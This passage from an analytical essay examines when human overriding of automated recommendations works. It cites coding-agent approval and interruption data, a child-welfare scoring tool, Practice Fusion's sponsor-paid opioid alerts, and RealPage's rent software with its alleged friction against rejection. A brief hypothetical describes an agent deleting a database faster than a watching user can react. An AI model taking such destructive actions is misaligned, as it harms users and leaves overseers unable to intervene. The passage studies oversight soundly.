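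Users reject 39% of the agent's plans for a whole task, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Plans come up less often and describe what the agent will do in terms of the user's goal, while a single command may be hard to interpret. The 39% doesn't measure how often users catch harm, though, because many probably just wanted the task done another way.

People can also supervise an agent by watching it and interrupting, and they rely less on approvals as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by the time they have used it 750 times. Over roughly the same span, interruptions rise from 5% of turns (stretches of work between one instruction and the next) to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step to watching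 and stepping in. The stated reasons for interrupting only partly support that interpretation. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others had nothing to do with errors, such as when a user already had enough to carry on alone.

Interrupting an agent works only when the harm develops slowly enough for someone to stop it. If an agent deletes a database in one command, nobody can react in time, but refusing permission would have prevented the deletion. Users who switch from approving actions to watching them therefore give up the ability to block an action before it happens, which is what made advice safer than action.

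Results can improve even as people intervene less. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. An improved agent that needed less correction would produce this pattern, but the success rate does not measure the rare, serious accidents that approvals are meant to prevent.

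### Where overriding worked

The hotline workers had information from the call itself, which the score did not include. They could also open the records from which the tool drew its inputs, so when the tool counted a family's history as zero, they could look up the true history. Most of the judges' information came from the same report that listed the tool's own risk factors. The best judges made good use of the additional facts in that report, but most judges would have done better to ignore them. Extra information helps only people who can tell which parts of it matter. Similarly, in an experiment with radiologists by Agarwal and colleagues (2023), which Angelova and colleagues cite, AI predictions improved average accuracy only when the radiologists also had contextual information.

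Some errors are also easier to notice than others. A low score beside a long record of earlier abuse looks wrong, while a slightly inaccurate forecast of whether someone will miss a court date is hard to spot. The direction of an error also matters. The hotline workers showed little sign of correcting scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale. De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite research on clerical errors in Maryland sentencing recommendations. Judges there tended to discount recommended sentences that were too long because of an error, but were more likely to go along with ones that were too short for violent offences.

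The most obvious difference between these cases is how much time people had to decide. The hotline workers had time to inspect the records. The judges generally decided from the report before the hearing, which usually took less than five minutes. A developer may face dozens or hundreds of permission requests in a day. At Jobindex, recruiters spend less time on each vacancy in busy periods. Kaya and Bogers think this may explain why the ratio varied from month to month, but they did not test it.

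Feedback probably matters too, but there is less evidence for it. Judges may learn from the newspapers that they wrongly released someone, but they get no sign when they wrongly detain someone, because a person in jail cannot show that he would have returned to court. This would lead judges to detain too readily, and the less skilled ones did become harsher after high-profile cases. Jobindex's recruiters can see how many candidates respond with interest, and their lists became more equal over the 27 months when they used the recommendations. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the recruiters were learning the software's strengths and weaknesses.

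None of these studies varied the conditions one at a time, and child protection, bail, recruiting and programming differ in many other ways. De-Arteaga and colleagues say their explanation for the hotline's success is likely but still needs testing. They also note that the workers had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and wonder whether people hired later would do as well.

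The tool showed workers a score without an explanation or the inputs behind it. If it had listed the inputs, workers might have spotted the false zeros. But they might also have trusted the list, stopped opening the original records, and repeated the tool's mistake.

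## Cases of recommendations built to serve someone else

The child-welfare hotline showed wrong scores by accident, but two American legal cases concerned recommendations that worked as their makers intended. Practice Fusion, which made health-record software, admitted that it had designed alerts for physicians to increase sales of a sponsor's opioids. RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, denies the US government's allegation that its product helped landlords charge more than competition would have allowed. In both cases, a person could reject any recommendation.

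Neither system had aims of its own, so any misalignment came from the people who designed and paid for the software. Both systems were much simpler than today's AI. Practice Fusion's alerts followed fixed rules, and RealPage combined statistical predictions with pricing rules. The cases therefore provide little evidence about an AI that acquires aims in training, but unlike the experiments, they involve real decisions made over several years.

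### Pain alerts that an opioid maker paid for

Practice Fusion gave its software to tens of thousands of clinicians for free and earned money from drug companies that sponsored alerts, which appeared while a clinician was seeing a patient and suggested something to consider. The best account is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion accepted as true in return for deferred prosecution. The *Statement of Facts* calls the sponsor "Pharma Co. X", which Seven Days, a Vermont newspaper, linked to Purdue Pharma.

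The two companies first discussed a tool to screen patients for the risk of opioid abuse, but did not pursue it. The sponsor worried that doctors had begun prescribing lower doses as the dangers of opioids became better known, and Practice Fusion offered to counteract this trend. In its sales presentation, Practice Fusion targeted patients who had never taken opioids and patients on immediate-release opioids, which are less dangerous than extended-release ones but earned the sponsor less. An internal forecast put the gain at 2,777 extra patients and $8.5–11.3 million in extra opioid revenue. The sponsor agreed to pay nearly $1 million, under a contract that included a promise to follow national guidelines.

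The alerts ran from July 2016 to spring 2019 and worked in three steps:

1. The software encouraged the clinician to record the patient's pain on a scale from 0 to 10.
2. If the patient had scored 4 or more at least twice in three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain, it suggested a questionnaire about how bad the pain was and how it affected the patient.
3. If the patient had scored 4 or more twice in four months, or had chronic pain and had completed the questionnaire, it called for a follow-up plan and offered a drop-down menu.

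The menu had nine entries in alphabetical order, including biofeedback, physical therapy, surgery and "Opioid Therapy (short-acting, long-acting/extended release)". The sponsor's marketers had asked for the menu to name extended-release opioids. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who lacked experience treating pain, approved the change.

The menu listed treatments alphabetically, which did not show that medical guidance preferred some over others. In March 2016, while the companies were designing the alerts, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised clinicians to prefer treatments other than opioids. It advised clinicians who did prescribe opioids to start with immediate-release ones, and to consider extended-release ones only for severe, continuous pain in patients who had taken immediate-release opioids daily for at least a week. Staff at both companies read this guidance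 and left it out of the alerts. The menu offered extended-release opioids even for people who had never taken an opioid.

### Why physicians' refusals did not screen it out

Physicians wrote every prescription themselves and could ignore the alerts or choose another treatment. Even so, Practice Fusion admitted that the alerts led to additional prescriptions of the sponsor's extended-release opioids. In December 2016 it told the sponsor that prescribing had shifted from immediate-release to extended-release opioids since the alerts began. The alerts eventually appeared more than 230 million times, and clinicians who received them prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not.

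The government's document does not give the size of the difference. The comparison alone is also weak evidence that the alerts increased prescribing, because clinicians who treat a lot of pain would trigger more alerts and prescribe more opioids anyway. The company's admission is better evidence that the alerts had an effect, but it does not show how large the effect was.

The government also did not report how often physicians disregarded the alerts. The scheme could have worked even if they disregarded nearly all of them. If the forecast of 2,777 extra patients was right, the sponsor gained one patient for about every 83,000 alerts. At the forecast revenue of $3,000–4,000 per patient, the sponsor would have recovered its payment with about 300 extra patients. No one could have detected an influence this small from an override rate, yet each extra patient faced a risk of addiction.

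Most of the other reasons for the failure lie in the design. Extended-release opioids are the right treatment for some patients, so the menu contained no obvious error for a physician to catch. Its fault was that it left something out, and only someone who already knew the guidance would have noticed the omission. The earlier alerts also drew attention to pain before the question of treatment came up, much as the farming analysts' agent influenced their recommendation through earlier decisions.

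Physicians also had little reason to be suspicious. In the U.S. Department of Justice's settlement announcement, *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, a senior official said that physicians rely on such software for "unbiased medical information". Practice Fusion's staff described the alerts internally as unbranded, so physicians would not have seen a drug name that might have revealed the sponsor. Expertise was no obvious protection either. The shift towards extended-release opioids was largest in emergency medicine, orthopaedics and pain medicine, and pain specialists should know these drugs best.

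Practice Fusion, unlike any single physician, could see results across thousands of patients. Of the 2,055 patients on extended-release opioids in its data, 805 (39%) reported less pain afterwards, the lowest share for any type of treatment it compared. Their pain may have been harder to treat, so the figure does not prove that the drugs worked less well. But it gave little reason to promote them, and the alerts continued for more than two years after Practice Fusion showed the sponsor this result.

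Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, of which about $26 million was a criminal fine and forfeiture for the conduct it admitted. The rest settled civil claims, including claims about thirteen other sponsored arrangements. These claims remain allegations except where they overlap with the admission. The company also had to get an independent organisation's approval before releasing any sponsored alert. Unlike a physician with a patient in the room, that organisation could see who had paid for an alert and how it worked. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States and Practice Fusion, Inc. Resolve Allegations of Violations*, prosecutors later alleged that the company had broken the agreement, and the two sides settled that allegation as well.

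### Rent recommendations and the cost of refusing them

RealPage is the largest US provider of software that recommends rents for apartment buildings. In August 2024 the Justice Department and several states sued it under antitrust law, and in January 2025 they added six property management companies to the suit. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the later settlement to the court, alleges that RealPage's software used confidential data from competing landlords, such as signed leases and renewal offers, to recommend prices to each of them. It also alleges that the software contained rules that tended to push rents above the competitive level. One rule set a range based on competitors' rents, with a "hard floor" and a "soft ceiling", so a recommendation could rise above the range but not fall below it.

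Landlords and their managers could decline the recommendations, but according to the complaint, as summarised in the American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026), RealPage made doing so difficult and time-consuming. The company also encouraged users to switch on "auto-accept", which applies recommended prices within set limits without further approval. In announcing the lawsuit, the U.S. Department of Justice also alleged that RealPage's pricing advisers monitored whether landlords complied.

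Even slight friction can discourage people from refusing a recommendation, because they weigh the trouble of refusing against what they themselves would gain. Suppose rejecting a price takes a manager half an hour, worth $15, and the recommended rent is $10 a month too high, so the tenant would overpay by $120 over a year. A manager who expects a correction to bring the landlord less than $15 will let the price stand, because the manager does not count the tenant's $120. If the hard floor worked as alleged, the friction also discouraged low rents more than high ones, because a manager had to override the software to set a rent below the floor, while the software itself could recommend one above the ceiling.

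Auto-accept goes further than friction, because the software then acts instead of advising, and a price within the limits stands unless somebody intervenes.

### RealPage's reply and the settlement

RealPage called the government's claims "devoid of merit" (Fortune, 2024). It also maintains that its data have historically pushed rents lower, and its chief executive described the software as helping operators make independent decisions, according to The Real Deal (2025). No trial has tested either side's account. The two sides settled in November 2025, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) states that the agreement is neither evidence against RealPage nor an admission by it. A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026, according to Dixon's *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (2026).

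Several of its terms concern the power to refuse:

| What the government alleged | What the settlement requires of RealPage |
|---|---|
| Declining a price was difficult and slow | It must not prohibit, discourage or impede a user's rejection of any price |
| RealPage steered users towards auto-accept | Each user must set the limits for automatic acceptance individually |
| RealPage encouraged loyalty to the recommendations | It must not reward users for accepting prices, or its staff for getting them to accept |
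| Recommendations could exceed the range but not fall below it | Users must be able to let prices go as far below the range as above it |
| Recommendations drew on competitors' confidential data | With narrow exceptions, the software must not use such data when recommending a price |

The settlement lasts seven years, though the government can end it after four, and a monitor will check compliance for at least the first three. The software may still make it harder to reject a price than to accept one, because the settlement allows auto-accept and lets property companies keep records in the software of why their staff rejected a price. Those records could help a company learn from good rejections, but an employer could also use them to make staff uncomfortable about rejecting prices.

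The limits on data may matter more to tenants than the right to refuse, because they change the recommendations and do not depend on whether a manager is willing to charge less. RealPage can still train its models on competitors' confidential data, but only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases.

Other cases have also ended without a ruling on the facts or are still under way. Strupp's *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (2026) reports that a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million that RealPage and landlords reached with renters. The defendants in those settlements deny wrongdoing, and the court has not decided who is right, according to the official website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't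 Affect Their Claims* reports that a group of states is still pressing its own claims.

### When the person who can refuse stands to gain

Practice Fusion's alerts harmed patients rather than physicians. But physicians have a duty to their patients, and would have had good reason to distrust the alerts' menu if they had known who paid for it. The override failed largely because they did not know.

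If the government is right, information would not have helped in the same way with rents. The Justice Department's complaint quotes a landlord who liked RealPage's product because it used other subscribers' data, and who called this "classic price fixing". The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on Willow Bridge, one of the property companies, alleges that landlords who used the software understood that it would probably align their prices. Such landlords would not reject the advice on learning its aim, because they shared it. The assumption that users share the values of those affected fails here.

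In a hypothetical example, a manager receives three recommendations, each for a different apartment, and knows exactly how each would affect the landlord's income.

| Recommendation | Effect on landlord per month | Effect on tenant per month | Manager's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the rent by $50, as rivals are also doing | +$50 | −$50 | Accepts |
| Raise the rent by $50 when rivals are not, leaving the apartment empty | −$200 | 0 (rents elsewhere) | Rejects |
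| Cut the rent by $50 on an apartment that would have let anyway | −$50 | +$50 | Rejects |

If all three took effect automatically, the landlord would lose $200 a month and the tenants would break even. With the manager's perfect judgement, the landlord would gain $50 and the tenants would lose $50. The manager is vigilant in Carey and Everitt's sense with respect to the landlord, but the tenants would be better off if nobody could override the software.

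A landlord's self-interest can protect tenants, but only if rivals set their rents separately. In the second row, the manager rejects a high rent because the apartment would stand empty while rivals charged less. If those rivals follow the same software and raise their rents too, the manager is in the situation described in the first row and no longer has a reason to refuse.

Some landlords might still prefer to undercut the others and fill their buildings. Tenants would benefit most when these landlords rejected the recommended rents, so if RealPage made rejecting them harder, as alleged, it would have done the most damage in these cases. Tenants can turn down an apartment, but that helps them only if another landlord nearby is charging less.
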